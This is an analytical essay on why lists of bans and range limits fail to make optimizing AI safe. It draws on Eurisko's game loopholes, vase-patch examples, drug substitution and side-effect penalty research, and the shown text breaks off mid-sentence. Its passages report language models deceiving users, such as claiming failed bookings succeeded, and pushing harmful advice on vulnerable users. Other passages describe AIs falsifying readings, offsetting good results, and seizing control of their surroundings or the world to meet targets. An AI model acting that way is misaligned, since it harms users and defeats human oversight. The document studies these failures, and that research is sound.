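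The game's designers had concluded from their own mathematical model that about 20 huge ships made the best fleet. Eurisko started from a fleet like that, altered it, simulated battles between the versions and drew design rules from the results. Its final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and covered in small missile launchers. In a typical tournament battle, the opponent sank about 15 of these ships in the first exchange of fire and lost five of its own 20. After five exchanges the opponent had no ships left. Eurisko's fleet won the 1981 national tournament, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before.

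Many of Eurisko's best ideas were loopholes. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100 and 82 became 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, so the ship fought on as before. In terms of range limits, the design kept the crew count just inside its bound.

The organizers then changed the rules to block Eurisko's strategies. One of Eurisko's ships was so small and agile that ordinary enemies couldn't hit it. In the final, Lenat pointed out to his opponent that the fleet could leave this ship in front while the others withdrew for repairs, and then restart the battle. The opponent surrendered, and the organizers abolished repairs. Eurisko had also designed fighters that flew to the battle without a carrier, which the new rules banned. Another rule required each fleet to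 hold back some ships as fuel tenders. Eurisko's fleet used warships for this and swapped them with damaged ships at the front, so the organizers made swapping slower.

According to Lenat's *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (1983), these changes opened more loopholes than they closed. In one new trick, a damaged ship fired on itself and sank so that it wouldn't reduce the whole fleet's agility. Eurisko's next entry, made up mainly of very fast ships with no armour, won the 1982 tournament.

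Doug Housman's 1982 draft of proposed changes, *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, shows the organizers' side. Its 15 items include a rule that a roll of 12 always hits a fighter, which would eliminate the unhittable ship. Human players had been finding gaps too. The rules limited the number of pilots, so many players tried to use robot pilots instead, and Housman suggested making the ban on robots more specific. According to a note in the draft, the proposed rule on large guns might itself cause disputes because of how it would interact with another rule.

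Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for the 1981 win and Eurisko 40%, because he looked over its work after every 12 hours or so of running time and removed rules he thought were bad. He does credit the program with finding the loopholes. The second fleet was also quite different from the first, with fast, unarmoured ships instead of slow, armoured ones. This one wargame is therefore good evidence that a patched rule book still contains winning loopholes, but weaker evidence that the next loophole closely resembles the last.

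The program also did nothing its owner disliked, since Lenat wanted to win and the game defines winning exactly. The organizers, however, had a value they hadn't written into the rules. They had expected more ordinary fleets and were chagrined when a bizarre one won. Lenat remarked that any 100-page model of the real world is bound to be incomplete. A list of range limits is a model of that sort.

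### Vases and the hope of a general rule

Armstrong's example in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* is a cleaning robot that rushes its work and knocks over a white vase. Its owners add a patch, "don't break any white vases", and the robot breaks a blue one. They add a patch for blue vases, then for red vases, mauve-turquoise vases, and black vases with cloisonné enamel.

Armstrong suggested that the robot should treat the patches as examples and work out what they have in common. Even the first patch requires some learning, because the robot has to recognize a white vase in any place and any light. From several vase patches, it might infer that it shouldn't break vases at all. More ambitiously, a system might start from bans on breaking vases, vacuuming the cat, bleaching paintings and obeying drunk people, and infer that it also shouldn't imprison small children. In the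 distance calculation, one wide learned ban would replace many narrow ones. Armstrong left open whether this could work, and whether the system would instead learn to manipulate the people who write the patches.

In the discussion below the post, one reader thought the vase story was unfair, since a child whose grandfather shouts at him for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that breaking blue ones is fine. Another gave a reason to expect the same of neural networks. Training tends to find simple rules before complicated ones, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a rule that also mentions colour. Someone replied that this was true for vases, but that the unwanted rule is sometimes the simpler one. If people reward an AI by pressing a button, the simplest rule that fits its experience may be that reward comes from the button, which would give it a reason to take control of the button.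 Armstrong later wrote in the same discussion that he no longer really agreed with his post, though he didn't say there which parts he had given up.

Armstrong's later view was more guarded, but he hadn't abandoned the idea. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he told Daniel Filan (2022) about an AI that learns from videos of happy people. The hypothesis that it should produce such videos always fits its training data best, since those videos are what it saw. The hypothesis that it should make real people happy fits less well, but much better than an irrelevant one about, for example, stock prices. Armstrong strongly believed that designers could exclude the first hypothesis fairly easily and would then find one close to what they meant. He added that he hadn't proved this, and that no theory shows such learning must succeed or must fail.

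He also described a small experiment that illustrates the difficulty. Each training image shows either two zeros or two ones, one above the other. People see two features in each image, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a program can use hundreds, because every curve of every digit is enough to tell the two kinds of image apart. It becomes clear which features matter only when the program is given images in which they no longer go together. A robot that has broken vases only in its owner's living room faces the same problem, because its patches fit a rule about vases, a rule about the living room and a rule about the owner's property equally well.

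A system that learns the right rule for vases has a broader ban than its owners would have written by hand. But that ban still has a boundary, and a thorough search will find whatever scores well just outside it.

### Christiano's objection and Yudkowsky's answer

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, accepted nearly all of this but doubted that it mattered. In a comment on the Arbital article, he wrote that a system built to maximize X, with an ad hoc penalty for some bad solutions, "looks totally doomed", so people are unlikely to build one. He argued that if people want something they can't define explicitly, they'll have to build a system that doesn't maximize an explicit definition. He read the article as an argument against a family of designs, and expected reasonable researchers to spend their time on designs that work or that fail for subtler reasons. He suspected that researchers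 who say nearest unblocked strategies aren't a problem may mean only this.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* makes a similar argument about a babysitting robot. It argues that nobody would really design one by adding patches, and that a better robot would treat the mother's wishes as unknown and learn them from what she does, such as blocking the door and screaming at it not to take the children to the park.

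Yudkowsky replied that he and Christiano might really disagree about whether advanced AI systems will maximize anything over a rich space of plans. Christiano had proposed "approval" agents, which choose whatever action a human overseer would rate most highly and were supposed to avoid this kind of search. Yudkowsky bet that the maximizing would reappear somewhere inside such an agent once somebody worked out in detail how it operates. He also said he would edit the article to state that the problem comes from this kind of search in rich domains where designers can't write down values precisely.

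The range-limit proposal is to maximize a task score subject to a list of bans, which is very nearly the design that Christiano called doomed. His prediction about what people would build has held up less well for patches than for explicit goals. As a reader of Armstrong's vase post observed, chatbot developers often add crude patches, such as an order never to use a certain word. But a chatbot doesn't maximize a written objective, so whether it then looks for the nearest unblocked alternative is a separate empirical question.

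### Banned drugs and their replacements

Arbital also says that when a government outlaws a profitable practice, people who expect no punishment for obeying only the letter of the law very often switch to something that barely complies. The article calls law-abiding humans a poor analogy for mathematical algorithms, and it names no particular law. Drug control is a good test of the claim because it resembles the heroin story and governments count the results.

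It meets all three conditions. Producers search for whatever sells, the space of possible molecules is enormous, and no legislature has an exact definition of a harmful intoxicant. The European Union Drugs Agency's *European Drug Report 2026* (2026) says that producers follow a "reactive replacement strategy", changing their ingredients and selling newer drugs to stay ahead of the law.

The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) keeps a register of new psychoactive substances, which are drugs of abuse that the international drug treaties didn't cover when they appeared. The register held 1,396 substances in October 2025 (UNODC, 2025) and 1,525 by August 2026 (UNODC, 2026), including 110 that countries first reported in 2025 or 2026. A new substance stays in a national market for less than two years on average. Drink and Drugs News' *NPS still being detected in Europe at a rate of one a week*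 reports 50 new substances in Europe for 2025 and 1,050 under observation. International bans arrive far more slowly. The UN's Commission on Narcotic Drugs added three substances to the controlled lists at its March 2026 session.

These totals don't show how many of the substances exist because of a ban. Chemists would presumably invent some new drugs without bans, and laboratories have got better at finding them. The pace also varies. UNODC's *101 newly emerged NPS reported in 2024* (2025) notes that 2022 had the fewest first reports in a decade.

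Most drug users haven't switched to the replacements. UN News (2026) reports that about 331 million people used drugs in 2024, including 256 million who used cannabis and 25 million who used cocaine. People who want a banned drug can often break the law to get it, so only some of them look for a legal substitute. An optimizer can't break a hard limit, so it searches only among the plans that remain. In this respect, the drug market probably understates how hard an optimizer would search for gaps in a list of limits.

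Some governments have tried banning whole classes of chemicals instead of one chemical at a time. In July 2025 China did this for the nitazenes, a family of very strong synthetic opioids. UNODC (2026) reported the following May that detections of another family, the orphines, had risen after the ban. The most commonly reported orphine, cychlorphine, is stronger than fentanyl but has a different structure from both the fentanyls and the nitazenes. Ten countries have found it, in 182 seizures and 78 fatal overdoses, most of which involved other drugs. Standard test strips and routine urine screens probably won't detect it.

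The Chinese ban can't be the whole explanation, because cychlorphine had been spreading since 2024. UNODC says only that the pattern is consistent with "adaptive substitution". But the class ban seems to have worked much as the distance calculation would suggest. It covered many similar molecules at once, and sellers turned to one that was less similar in structure but had much the same effect on users. The UK government's drug advisers have now recommended banning the orphines as a class too.

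Both bans define a class by chemical structure, but buyers care about the effect. For all these drugs, the effect comes largely from the same opioid receptor in the brain. A law against everything that activates this receptor would leave no substitute of this kind. It would also ban the morphine that hospitals give after surgery, so legislators would have to write exceptions, and producers would look for drugs that fit them.

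## How every listed variable can stay in range while value is lost

Every measurement can stay in range while people lose a great deal, even when the list names the right variables and the bans have no gaps. This can happen because each limit applies to one variable at a time, the variable is often an average over many people, and the check relies on a measurement that the optimizer may be able to influence. Keeping the measurements in range can also be harmful in itself, because an optimizer may take extreme measures to prevent change.

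### Every variable at its worst edge

Suppose an AI runs a city under 20 range limits, on air quality, income, hours of sleep and so on, and each range covers the values of the past century. Like the factory AI, it takes what it can from each variable, until every one of them is among the worst 5% of its past values. Each reading is permitted, because the city has seen days when that variable was as low. If the variables are independent, so that knowing one gives no information about the others, the chance that a past day had all 20 this low is

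0.05²⁰ ≈ 10⁻²⁶

Someone who had checked such a city every second since the Big Bang, about 4 × 10¹⁷ times, would have had less than one chance in 200 million of ever seeing this state. The record shows that people can live with each reading separately, but not whether they can live with all of them at once. The combination may also be worse than the sum of its parts, because people usually get through one kind of trouble by relying on something else, such as savings after losing a job or good neighbours during an illness.

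Real variables tend to move together, which makes the combination less rare. If the 20 variables follow bell curves and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the chance of finding them all in their worst 5% on the same day rises to about 1 in 14,000, or two or three days in a century. With a correlation of 1, meaning that they move in perfect step, the chance is 1 in 20. But the days when all the variables were that bad were probably days of war or famine, so a state can be statistically normal without being acceptable.

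A designer could add a limit on the variables' joint values. One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance D, defined by

D² = (v − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ)

Here v is the list of readings, μ is the list of their averages, and Σ is a table of how much each variable varies and how closely each pair moves together. For independent variables, D² is the sum of the squared distances from average, with each distance measured in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread). *Complex systems dynamics in aging* illustrates the idea with body size. Among American adults, a height of 140 cm is about as rare as one of 194 cm, but the combination of 140 cm and 133 kg is much rarer than 194 cm and 133 kg.

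This distance is related to health. *Composite Measure of Physiological Dysregulation as a Predictor of Mortality* applied it to blood fats, hormones and other biological markers in 3,279 people. Each additional standard deviation of distance was associated with a 42% higher death rate, after adjusting for age and an index of 85 health problems. Either one extreme marker or several moderate ones can produce a large distance, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the combination.

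The worst 5% of a bell curve starts 1.64 standard deviations below average, so if the city's 20 independent variables were all at that point, D² would be about 54. D² was below about 31 on 95% of past days, and a joint limit of 31 would rule that state out. The AI could still lower all 20 variables to 1.25 standard deviations below average, which puts each in about its worst tenth. People would be better off than in the first state, but the chance that a past day had all 20 variables that low is still only about 3 × 10⁻²⁰. Most past days with a D² near 31 had a mix of very good and very bad readings, whereas the AI would choose a state in which all 20 are bad.

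With a correlation of 0.5, the joint limit doesn't help here. The state with every variable at the edge of its worst 5% has a D² of only about 5, because the variables tend to fall together in the record. A joint limit mainly excludes combinations that break past patterns, such as good incomes in a town that has lost its parks. For 20 variables, the designer has to estimate 190 correlations. *Robust Physiological Metrics From Sparsely Sampled Networks* notes that the measure also assumes the variables jointly follow a bell curve.

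Even a very weak optimizer can fail this way. Any planning program that solves the factory problem correctly will find the corner where every attribute is at its limit. A more capable system can do more damage mainly because it can push more variables at once.

### Normal averages and unlucky people

Suppose the list includes the average health of 100 people, each of whom starts at 20 units. An AI lowers two of them to 1 unit and raises the other 98 to about 20.4. The average is still 20, but two people are close to death. An optimizer has a reason to do this whenever it can gain something from a few people that it can't get from the rest.

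Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced such a case in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn approval from simulated users who came to it with problems such as drug use or a temptation to steal. In one version, 98% of the users approved of sound advice. The other 2% were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and approved when it encouraged the harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognize the 2% from details of their background and encouraged the behaviour only in them. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not change.

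This model would have stayed within a limit of 5% harmful replies even if every reply to the vulnerable users did harm. Williams and colleagues designed the users' feedback to be exploitable, so the experiment doesn't show how many real users would reward such replies. It does show that the harm was concentrated on the vulnerable users because the model could get the highest approval only by treating the two groups differently.

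Language models serving a business can put more pressure on vulnerable customers than on others when the business gives them a hidden goal. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) set up 15 language models as customer assistants, each with an instruction from the business that the customer couldn't see. In one scenario, a fictional airline wanted customers to accept a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund. When a customer mentioned being very short of money, the assistant used that as a reason why they should take the voucher. Across nine open-source models, the hidden goal raised the use of such pressure by 10.4 percentage points more for customers who disclosed money trouble than for otherwise identical customers who said money was no issue. For customers in distress, the extra rise was 6.7 points. An average over all customers would hide both differences.

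The pattern had exceptions. The same models put less of this pressure on customers who said they knew little than on those who said they were well informed. GPT-6.1-sol, the newest OpenAI model in the test, pushed the hidden goal in at most 2.1% of replies. A model therefore doesn't need great capability to fail this way, and great capability alone doesn't cause the failure, although a system that knows more about each person can choose its targets more precisely.

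Separate limits for separate groups would help if the designer knew which groups to use. But 20 yes-or-no traits define more than a million groups, most of them too small to measure. A minimum for each person avoids having to choose groups. It works for variables that somebody can measure person by person, such as income, but less well for loneliness or trust.

### Normal readings of an abnormal world

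A limit applies to a measurement, which can stay in range even when the thing it measures gets worse. In another of their experiments, Williams and colleagues trained the model as a booking assistant whose booking tool returned an error. The simulated user couldn't see the error and tended to give bad feedback when told about it. The model learned to report that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it instead tried to talk the user out of the trip, or acted as if it had never tried to book. User satisfaction, the measured variable, looked normal even though no user had a ticket.

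A system can also keep its readings normal by not observing what would disturb them. In *Information is Power* (2021), Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues placed agents in a simulated world with two rooms, one empty and one full of moving particles. Each agent could see only the area around it. Some agents used the method from *SMiRL* (2019), which rewards an agent for observing what its past experience led it to expect. When this reward depended only on what the agent could see, the agent often stayed in the empty room, where its observations were steady while the particles kept moving in the other room.

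In an early post on reduced-impact AI, Armstrong proposed checking an AI against a huge number of measurements, including the GDP of every country, the sewage pumped through every city and the number of funny cat pictures people view. He conceded that the AI could in theory take over the cosmos and leave all of these nearly unchanged. He thought it more plausible that the AI would leave unchanged whatever process reports them. He expected more measurements, taken in more varied ways, to make this harder and less worthwhile.

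The capability required for this failure depends on who or what produces the reading. A small language model can mislead a user who sees only its messages. An AI would need far more capability to falsify a country's economic statistics consistently, because banks and tax offices keep their own records. Arbital's *Low impact* describes a more extreme case, in which an AI edits people's brains so that they don't notice the changes it makes.

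### A capped objective in an uncertain world

Capping the objective seems to remove the motive for all this. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* lists five ways for an AI to make widgets: the conventional way, an efficient way, an innovative way, dominating the world's widget industry, and taking over the world. An AI that wants as many widgets as possible prefers the last. If its target is 15 widgets and the efficient way always makes exactly 15, it already has the best possible score. In a static world, it gains nothing by taking resources from anything else, so the pressure on the other variables disappears. (Nothing protects them either, since every plan that makes exactly 15 is equally good.)

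In an uncertain world, Armstrong's variance argument brings the pressure back. His two-part formula for the expected value of −(v − 15)² comes from a short calculation. Let m be the average of output v over everything that might happen. Split the distance from the target into two parts, v − 15 = (v − m) + (m − 15), and square it:

(v − 15)² = (v − m)² + 2(v − m)(m − 15) + (m − 15)²

The average of (v − m)² is the variance of v, the usual measure of how much it fluctuates. The middle term averages to zero because v − m does. The last term is a constant, so averaging leaves it unchanged. Adding these averages and reversing the sign gives Armstrong's formula, −var(v) − (m − 15)².

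Once average output is on target, the expected score depends only on the variance. If the sources of disturbance are independent, and each adds to or subtracts from output, the variance is the sum of their contributions. Suppose machine failures contribute 2.5, late deliveries 1, strikes 0.4, and the chance that a government closes the factory 0.1. The expected score is then −4. Better maintenance and bigger stocks could raise it to −0.5. After that, the AI can raise it only by preventing strikes or making sure that no government can close the factory. In general, the AI can raise its expected score by controlling anything that disturbs v.

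The best reason to doubt that the remaining gains would lead to a takeover is that they are small. If the objective also subtracted 0.2 points for the effort of controlling a government, the AI would leave the government alone, because control would gain it only 0.1. But the objective has to include that penalty, and a more capable AI may need less effort to control a government. An AI with modest abilities reduces variance by servicing its machines, but the danger from the same incentive grows steeply with capability.

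The calculation is different for the flat target of 20 to 30 widgets. Suppose ordinary output follows a bell curve with an average of 25 and a standard deviation of 2. Output is then in range 98.8% of the time. Halving the standard deviation raises this to 99.9999%, and further smoothing gains almost nothing. The remaining risk is of rare disasters such as a war or a forced shutdown, and preventing those takes more power over other people than preventing breakdowns does.

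One commenter on Armstrong's post argued that nearly any goal involves reducing variance somewhat, if only because a rival with different goals might take over the world. An AI able to take over would have to consider whether others could too. This makes the problem less specific to targets and ranges, but it also means that a cap doesn't avoid it.

Trained agents already take control of their surroundings, on a small scale, to make them predictable. Rhinehart and colleagues rewarded some agents for keeping their beliefs about the whole environment stable, including the parts they couldn't see. These agents searched for moving particles and froze them. In a shooting game, they hunted down monsters, though they weren't rewarded for kills. Rhinehart and colleagues warn that such an agent might trap or destroy living things if released among them without safeguards. The experiments show how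 readily an agent finds ways to control its surroundings when it is rewarded directly for predictability. They don't show that a target of 15 widgets would have the same effect.

Reducing surprise isn't bad in itself. *SMiRL* points out that people build homes and supply them with water and power for much the same reason. But the most stable arrangement need not be a good one. *Prediction and Adaptation in an Evolving Chaotic Environment* describes an agent that forces a chaotic system into a pattern the agent chooses. The agent can predict more accurately by choosing a pattern that is easy to keep stable, whether or not the pattern is useful for anything else.

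### Offsetting a good result

Offsetting means undoing the effects of a plan so that a monitored quantity returns to its baseline, the level it would have had without the plan. Arbital gives the example of an AI that cures cancer and then keeps the world's annual death statistics constant.

Range limits can lead an AI to cause harm to keep a variable in range. Suppose 60 million people die each year, 10 million of them from cancer, and the permitted range is 55 to 65 million deaths. Curing cancer would reduce deaths to 50 million, which is out of range. If the AI's task is to cure cancer, its highest-scoring plan within the range is to cure it and cause 5 million other deaths. Removing the lower limit on deaths fixes this problem. But the cure would also make the population grow and hospital incomes fall, and either change could take another listed variable out of range.

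Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, showed offsetting in a simple program. A vase moves along a conveyor belt and will break if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off, and receives a penalty for as long as the world differs from how it would have been if the agent had done nothing. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off, collected the points, and then put the vase back on the belt to break. The agent was a table of values for a tiny grid, so offsetting requires hardly any capability, and a stronger system has more ways to do it.

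Banning all offsetting would be a mistake. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses a robot that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind may knock over a vase inside. Closing the door undoes an effect of the robot's own action, which everyone would want it to do. The paper distinguishes effects that are only steps towards the task, like the open door, from effects that are the point of the task, like the unbroken vase.

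*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) suggests using the task reward to draw that line. Designers can't list everything an agent should leave alone, but they can reasonably say what the task is meant to achieve, and the reward can penalize the agent for undoing that result. Lindner and colleagues reply that a reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also be large enough to make it ignore side effects. If the reward continues after the task is done, the agent also has a reason to resist being switched off. They regard offsetting as an unsolved problem.

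Exempting every consequence of the task from the limits would permit too much. An example on Arbital is an AI that has to paint all cars pink. People should be free to notice the new colour, but if the paint consists of tiny machines that copy themselves, their spread is also a consequence of the task. Deciding which consequences are acceptable requires the value judgements that the limits were supposed to make unnecessary.

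### Stasis, and the option of doing nothing

An optimizer may also keep the listed variables in range by preventing the world from changing. Weather is a standard example. It is chaotic, so tiny disturbances grow into large ones, and anything an AI does will eventually change the weather somewhere. If weather is on the list, an AI that can foresee this might find nearly every action forbidden. Arbital suggests that the AI might then build a system to control the weather so that its later actions no longer change it. In a more extreme version, the AI spreads across galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies close to its expected state.

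Two readers debated this danger under Armstrong's early post. Yudkowsky predicted that an AI with a large penalty on change would use molecular machines on a vast scale to cancel the effects of its own existence. The other reader replied that the AI could always do nothing. If the task score U lies between 0 and 1 and the AI maximizes U minus the penalty, doing nothing scores at least 0 because it carries no penalty. A plan with a penalty above 1 scores less than 0, so the AI would never choose it. The designers need only a penalty that is above 1 for molecular machines on that scale and below U for some useful plan.

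Yudkowsky answered with a story about an AI in a sealed box that correctly answers "yes" to a mathematical question. Seeing the answer makes someone sneeze, which prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI foresees this, breaks out and destroys Florida in the most hurricane-like way it can. His opponent objected that the penalty depended on the AI's probabilities, and that a sneeze doesn't noticeably change the probability of a hurricane because it is one of countless random influences on the weather. Another reader then described effects the AI could predict, in which its answer proves a theorem that leads to a new energy technology. Yudkowsky agreed that one predictable effect of this kind was enough. His opponent still defended a much narrower design, which counted effects for only an hour and destroyed everything in the box except the answer, but doubted that a more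 useful version was possible.

An AI can always stay within its limits by doing nothing if the limits compare the world with what would have happened without the AI. It can't always do so if the limits are fixed ranges taken from the past, because variables can leave those ranges without the AI doing anything. Suppose 20 independent variables are each in range 95% of the time. All 20 are in range at once only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). An AI that had to keep them all in range would break its limits most of the time by doing nothing, so it would have to intervene.

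Krakovna and colleagues found this behaviour too. In their simulated restaurant, a dish of sushi travels along a belt towards a customer. They tested three kinds of penalty. When the penalty compared the world with its starting state, two of the three led the agent to take the sushi off the belt so that nobody could eat it. Comparing the world with one in which the agent did nothing stopped the interference, but that baseline led to the broken vase.

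Stopping a customer's lunch takes no more capability than offsetting does, but controlling the weather takes a great deal. Early tests are therefore a poor guide to later behavior. According to Arbital, a weak AI may know of only a few links between its actions and the rest of the world, so it may appear to leave most things alone. As it becomes more capable, it discovers more of its effects and more ways to cancel them.

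## Whether a longer list makes the system safer

Adding a limit to the list can only rule out plans, but the AI's best remaining plan may do more harm than the one it replaces. The AI that cured cancer and then caused other deaths caused those deaths only because its list set a minimum number of deaths. The argument for long lists is that limits on enough variables would rule out every harmful plan.

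### Describing the world with billions of variables

Armstrong and Levinstein work out this case in the most detail. In their set-up, the AI turns on when it receives a signal sent along a wire and through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let X be the event that the signal arrives and ¬X the event that it doesn't. The AI has a low impact if the world will probably look much the same after X as after ¬X.

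In full detail the two worlds never match, if only because one of them contains a working AI. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore use coarse-graining, which means treating two worlds as the same when they differ only in details that nobody has chosen to track. Their examples of variables to track include the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the speed at which Jupiter's moon Io rotates, and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The world vector V_w is the list of values that all these variables take in a world w. Worlds with the same vector form a cell, and the penalty is the largest change that turning on the AI makes to the probability of any cell:

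R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

The definitions can be rough. "Closing numbers" can mean whatever a particular wire carries. If the AI abolished the stock exchange, the wire would carry blanks or noise, which would also count as a change. But the list can't include the AI's own electricity use, because that differs between X and ¬X whatever the AI does.

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables, so 30 yes-or-no variables give more than a billion cells. Since a plan has to satisfy every constraint, Armstrong and Levinstein expect that unintended high-impact plans become harder to find "fairly rapidly" as the list grows.

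Arithmetic supports the view that a longer list makes the system safer. Suppose 10³⁰ harmful plans would help the AI with its task, and each variable independently rules out a tenth of those that remain. After k variables, 0.9ᵏ × 10³⁰ harmful plans are left. This number drops below one at k = 656, so a billion variables would be far more than enough. If a more capable AI can think of ten times as many plans, the designers need only 22 more variables.

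The weak point is the assumption of independence, because an AI that controls the instruments, or the people who read them, can make a billion readings look normal with a single plan. If one harmful plan in a trillion works this way, 10¹⁸ harmful plans remain however long the list is. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge in a footnote that an extremely powerful AI could take control of the world and set the variables to any values it wanted. They hope the list will stop the AI earlier, because it can't gain that much power without disturbing some of the variables.

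A cap on the task score makes this hope more reasonable. In Armstrong's early post, *The mathematics of reduced impact*, the AI gets no credit for paperclips beyond the first thousand, so it has little to gain from taking over the world.

The formula for R has a flaw that gets worse as the list grows. Suppose 1,000 yes-or-no variables would each be a coin toss without the AI, and the AI forces 500 of them to "no" and leaves the rest to chance. This changes each cell's probability from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to either 0 or 2⁻⁵⁰⁰. R is therefore about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹, so the AI receives almost no penalty for controlling half the variables. The earlier post avoids this by adding up the changes over all cells, which in this example gives almost 2, the highest possible value.

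The weight μ of the penalty is harder to get right. The obvious method is to start with a weight so large that the AI does nothing and lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that the weight could be lowered a million times without harm before one reduction skips the safe settings altogether. There may be no safe setting, because people would talk about anything the AI achieved, and this could affect economic policy or the development of other AIs. A longer list makes a safe setting less likely because it counts more of the effects of useful work.

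### Variables that move together

A long list may also protect things that aren't on it. Suppose friendship has always gone together with free time, travel and phone calls. An AI that keeps those three at normal levels then seems likely to keep friendship fairly normal too. The connection might break under optimization, as in the towns with good incomes and no parks, but it's possible to work out how much protection it gives until then.

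*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy by its correlation r with what people value, measured in the situations that come up under a base policy (some ordinary way of behaving, such as typical human driving). In situations that ordinary behaviour never reaches, the proxy and what people value can differ by any amount.

In one example, an AI controls a few of the cars in a traffic simulator. When people drive normally, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But an AI trained to maximize average speed used its cars to block the ramps onto the highway. Traffic on the highway moved freely while the drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. On a score based on total commute time, where zero is ideal, ordinary driving got −2.28 and the AI got −57.38.

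Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, prove a bound that also applies to a listed and an unlisted variable. If the AI keeps the average of the listed variable at its ordinary level, the average of the unlisted one can fall by at most

√(1 − r²) × √χ²

standard deviations. Here χ² measures how far the AI's behaviour has moved from the base policy. If the AI seeks out situations that make up a fraction f of ordinary experience and avoids all others, χ² is 1/f − 1. The table gives the largest possible fall in standard deviations.

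| Situations the AI keeps to | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 | r = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worst half of ordinary ones | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 100 | 8.6 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 87 | 44 | 14 |
| Ones that never ordinarily occur | no limit | no limit | no limit |

These are worst cases, and many variables can't fall that far. With a longer list, r is the correlation between the unlisted variable and the best weighted sum of all the listed ones. Adding a variable never lowers this correlation, so protection rises gradually with the length of the list. But raising r from 0.9 to 0.99 only cuts the possible fall to about a third, while the possible fall becomes ten times as large if the AI moves from situations that occur one time in 100 to those that occur one time in 10,000. Once the AI creates a situation that has never occurred, the correlation gives no protection.

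Keeping the AI close to ordinary behaviour preserves the correlation but limits how much the AI can improve. When Laidlaw and colleagues penalized departures from the base policy, the traffic score rose to −1.15, better than ordinary driving and close to the −0.93 of an AI trained on commute time. In a pandemic simulator whose proxy left out the political damage restrictions cause, the best penalty improved the score only from −12.26 to −10.24, while training on the true goal reached −2.65.

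Relying on a list can also cause problems when the list is incomplete. Liu and colleagues trained agents to do well under the worst true goal that had a given correlation with the proxy. One version of their method assumed that the true goal was a weighted sum of known features. It had the best worst-case results when that assumption held, but did worse when they tested it on goals with features missing from its list, such as political cost. The performance of the version without that assumption dropped very little.

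### A future that lacks only boredom

In his essay *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that a nearly complete list of human values could still lead to a future with almost nothing of worth in it. The argument rests on four premises:

1. Valuable things exist only because something that values them acts to create them.
2. Most possible minds don't share human values, which come from the particular history of human evolution.
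3. Human values have many parts, and losing certain single parts is enough to make the future nearly worthless.
4. A mind that lacks one of these parts won't repair the gap, because by its own standards nothing is missing.

Yudkowsky's main example is boredom. He imagines a mind with almost every human value except the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend, but doesn't care whether it really has. A third makes real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible.

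Yudkowsky argues that a mind could succeed without getting bored. Animals that never try anything new miss opportunities, but he expects an efficient mind to explore only while exploring is useful and then repeat the best option it has found. Competition might prolong the exploring, because a mind with rivals in a changing world has to keep learning. But it would preserve only the kinds of novelty that help a mind win, and an AI without serious rivals wouldn't need even those.

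The argument depends most on its third premise. Yudkowsky claims only that more than one such part exists, not that every part is like this, and he leaves the full defence to his other essays. The examples are persuasive, since few people would choose an eternity of one repeated moment, however good, but they don't show how many other values are as critical as novelty, or how much of each has to survive.

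The boredom example is also a weaker objection to range limits than to a nearly correct set of goals. A mind that maximizes everything except novelty has a reason to rebuild the world around one experience, but an AI under range limits has to leave the listed variables roughly as they are. If people replayed one moment forever, they would stop traveling, publishing new books and varying what they ate, so a list that included any of these would rule out that future without mentioning boredom. The list would not rule out a superficial imitation of variety, such as books that differ in every sentence but tell the same story. If the imitation freed resources for its task, the AI would choose it, and as the fourth premise implies, it would have no motive to avoid doing so.

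### How much information a safe objective needs

Yudkowsky's argument leaves open how detailed an objective has to be. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy derive a minimum level of detail. In their model, a designer has preferences over outcomes, and an outcome can be everything the AI will ever observe. The true reward r\* gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1. It is too complex to write down, so the designer gives the AI a substitute reward r̂ that never changes. The AI then learns exactly how its environment works and picks the plan with the highest expected r̂.

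Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if its average true reward falls below a chosen threshold V†, which lies between two levels, V₀ and V̄. V₀ is the best average true reward that a policy can get if it knows nothing about the world or about what people want. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network, for example, falls over and lies there, useless but harmless, so V₀ is roughly the value of the world before anyone uses the AI. V̄ is the best average true reward that a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal can get. The researchers expect V̄ to be close to zero and far below V₀, because such a robot would skilfully rearrange the world to suit its goal.

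They prove that, to stay out of catastrophe, r̂ must contain at least

D ÷ p

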